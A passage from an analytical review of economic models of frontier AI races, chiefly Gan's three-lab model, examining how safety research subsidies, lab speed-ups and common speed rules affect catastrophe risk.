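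Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reached a related conclusion about countries. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Helping it to catch up could therefore bring the danger forward. (Trager also worked on the model behind the web app and on Blomquist and colleagues' study, so these works are not independent of one another.)

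These findings seem to conflict with the advice to help the careless developer, but they concern a different kind of help. A company can use cheap computing to develop AI faster. A published safeguard that suits its models is harder to use for that purpose, although the company may still speed up because it feels safer.

Subsidising the more careful developer can also be the wrong choice. If "careful" means believing that safety is hard to achieve, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is better when the two developers' beliefs are far apart but can be worse when they are closer. If "careful" means fearing a disaster more, subsidising the less careful developer is often better, because it would cut corners under pressure while its careful rival mostly would not.

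Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at many chosen model settings but did not prove them. Their comparisons involve only two developers, who choose once and buy only computing. The model is more useful as a warning that small subsidies can have the opposite effect from large ones than as a guide to whom a government should fund.

### Gan's race between three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the benefit of safety research a race between labs would cancel. Gan extends his model of a single developer to three competing labs. Each lab uses a fixed 5 per cent of its computing for safety research, chooses how much to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. The dangerous period begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.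 In the model, if each lab uses half its computing for capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs ruins them all, but a lab that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A year of safety research at the normal rate builds up enough knowledge to cut all later danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Delay therefore helps by letting knowledge build up, but it also leaves the world exposed for longer at each stage.

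Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A racing lab will accept another month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.083. Of that required reduction, 0.075 comes from the fear of losing the prize, 0.005 from the lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.0025 from ordinary impatience for profits. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025.

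Gan then required every lab to spend more on safety:

| Safety's share of computing | Capability research when labs race | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The extra safety research lowers the risk a good deal, but the labs respond by speeding up. By a rough calculation from Gan's other results, a safety share of 25 per cent would have lowered the risk to about 46 per cent if the labs had kept to their old speed. In the last row, safety and capability research together take all the computing, so the labs serve no customers. The model allows this because it ignores revenue from customers during the race. Real companies need that revenue, so Gan may overstate how much they would speed up.

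Shared research is more like an increase in the productivity of safety work than a larger safety budget. A 25 per cent increase in productivity would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept to their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. Doubling productivity would cut the risk to 44 per cent, compared with 32 per cent at the old speed. Across the improvements Gan tested, the speed-up cancelled 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than in Trager's model, where the whole reduction can be lost.

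The common speed rule lowers the risk much further, to about 6 per cent, but this version of the rule is extreme. Every lab spends only 0.06 per cent of its computing on capability research, and the dangerous period lasts 69 months instead of 18. If the rule may delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the risk is 47 per cent, not much better than the 53.6 per cent that labs reach by racing with a safety share of 25 per cent. The advantage of speed rules over research therefore depends heavily on how long a delay governments would enforce.

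One lab can't replace the rule by slowing down alone. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls to 57 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, doesn't provide such a rule either, because it covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

### Which assumptions drive Gan's numbers?

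Gan describes his calibration as illustrative. He took the 75 per cent risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and both figures are that group's judgements. He also took the example's 40 per cent risk under strict regulation and treated it as the effect of a 12-month pause. This assumption determines how productive safety research is in the model.

He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, and then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that they would. The model therefore can't test whether competition is what makes real labs hurry. Changing one input at a time moves the results a long way:

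| Change to the model | Capability research when labs race | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| Prize is a quarter of the industry's value, not half | 8.4% | 49% | 5.8% |
| Prize is three-quarters of its value | 95% | 81% | 5.8% |
| Safety research is a quarter less productive | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
| Dangerous period lasts 36 months at full speed | 33% | 66% | 3.8% |
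| Risk at full speed is 25%, with the model refitted | 50% | 25% | 3.8% |

The common rule does better than racing in every row, but the margin ranges from 21 to 82 percentage points. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of competition makes the labs choose a 50 per cent share, and the method breaks down. Gan argues that his figure should be higher than ordinary estimates, such as the 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers, because it assumes that the dangerous period arrives and that nobody slows down. Someone who rejects that argument and uses the survey figures can't get an answer from this calibration.

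The productivity of safety research matters most. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, waiting would only prolong the danger, and neither racing labs nor cooperating ones would slow down. The model also holds each lab's safety effort fixed, so labs can't respond to free research by doing less themselves. Economists have found this kind of crowding out in other industries, so the real gain from a subsidy could be smaller than in Gan's model.

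### Do subsidies support speed rules or delay them?

On one view, research subsidies and speed rules depend on each other. A delay is useful only if people learn something during it, and in a companion paper Gan cites Amodei's proposal to spend the time gained from slower development on safety research. Research also makes rules easier to accept by lowering the cost of safeguards, since a government would find it easier to require a safeguard that adds 1 per cent to a developer's costs than one that adds 5 per cent. Early knowledge protects every later stage, so there is a case for funding the research before any rule exists.

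On the other view, subsidies replace rules. This can be sensible, since safer methods reduce the need for delay. Extra research is worth most when there is no speed rule. In Gan's race, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the risk by 21 points without a speed rule, but by less than 2 under the common rule.

Governments may fund research instead of passing rules that are still needed. Grants are cheap, companies like them, and ministers can point to them when asked what they are doing about AI. American power companies founded the Electric Power Research Institute under the threat of a federal research agency, but that dispute was over who would run the research, not over a safety rule. No study appears to have tested whether safety funding has delayed AI regulation.

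In Gan's figures, if the strict common rule has a 20 per cent chance of becoming law, the overall risk is about 61 per cent. A subsidy that makes safety research 25 per cent more productive but lowers the rule's chance to 18 per cent reduces the risk to about 55 per cent. The subsidy raises the overall risk only if it lowers the rule's chance below about 8 per cent.

The answer changes if a rule limiting speed is likely. If the rule has a 60 per cent chance of becoming law, a fall to 53 per cent is enough to cancel the benefit of the subsidy. People who disagree about funding safety research may therefore be disagreeing about how close governments are to limiting speed.

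A funder who worries about this can support research that a speed rule would need. The AI Futures Project's proposal includes a monthly ceiling on risk, and outside assessors would estimate each company's risk. They can't do that reliably without better ways to measure how dangerous a model is, so funding that work makes the rule easier to write and enforce.
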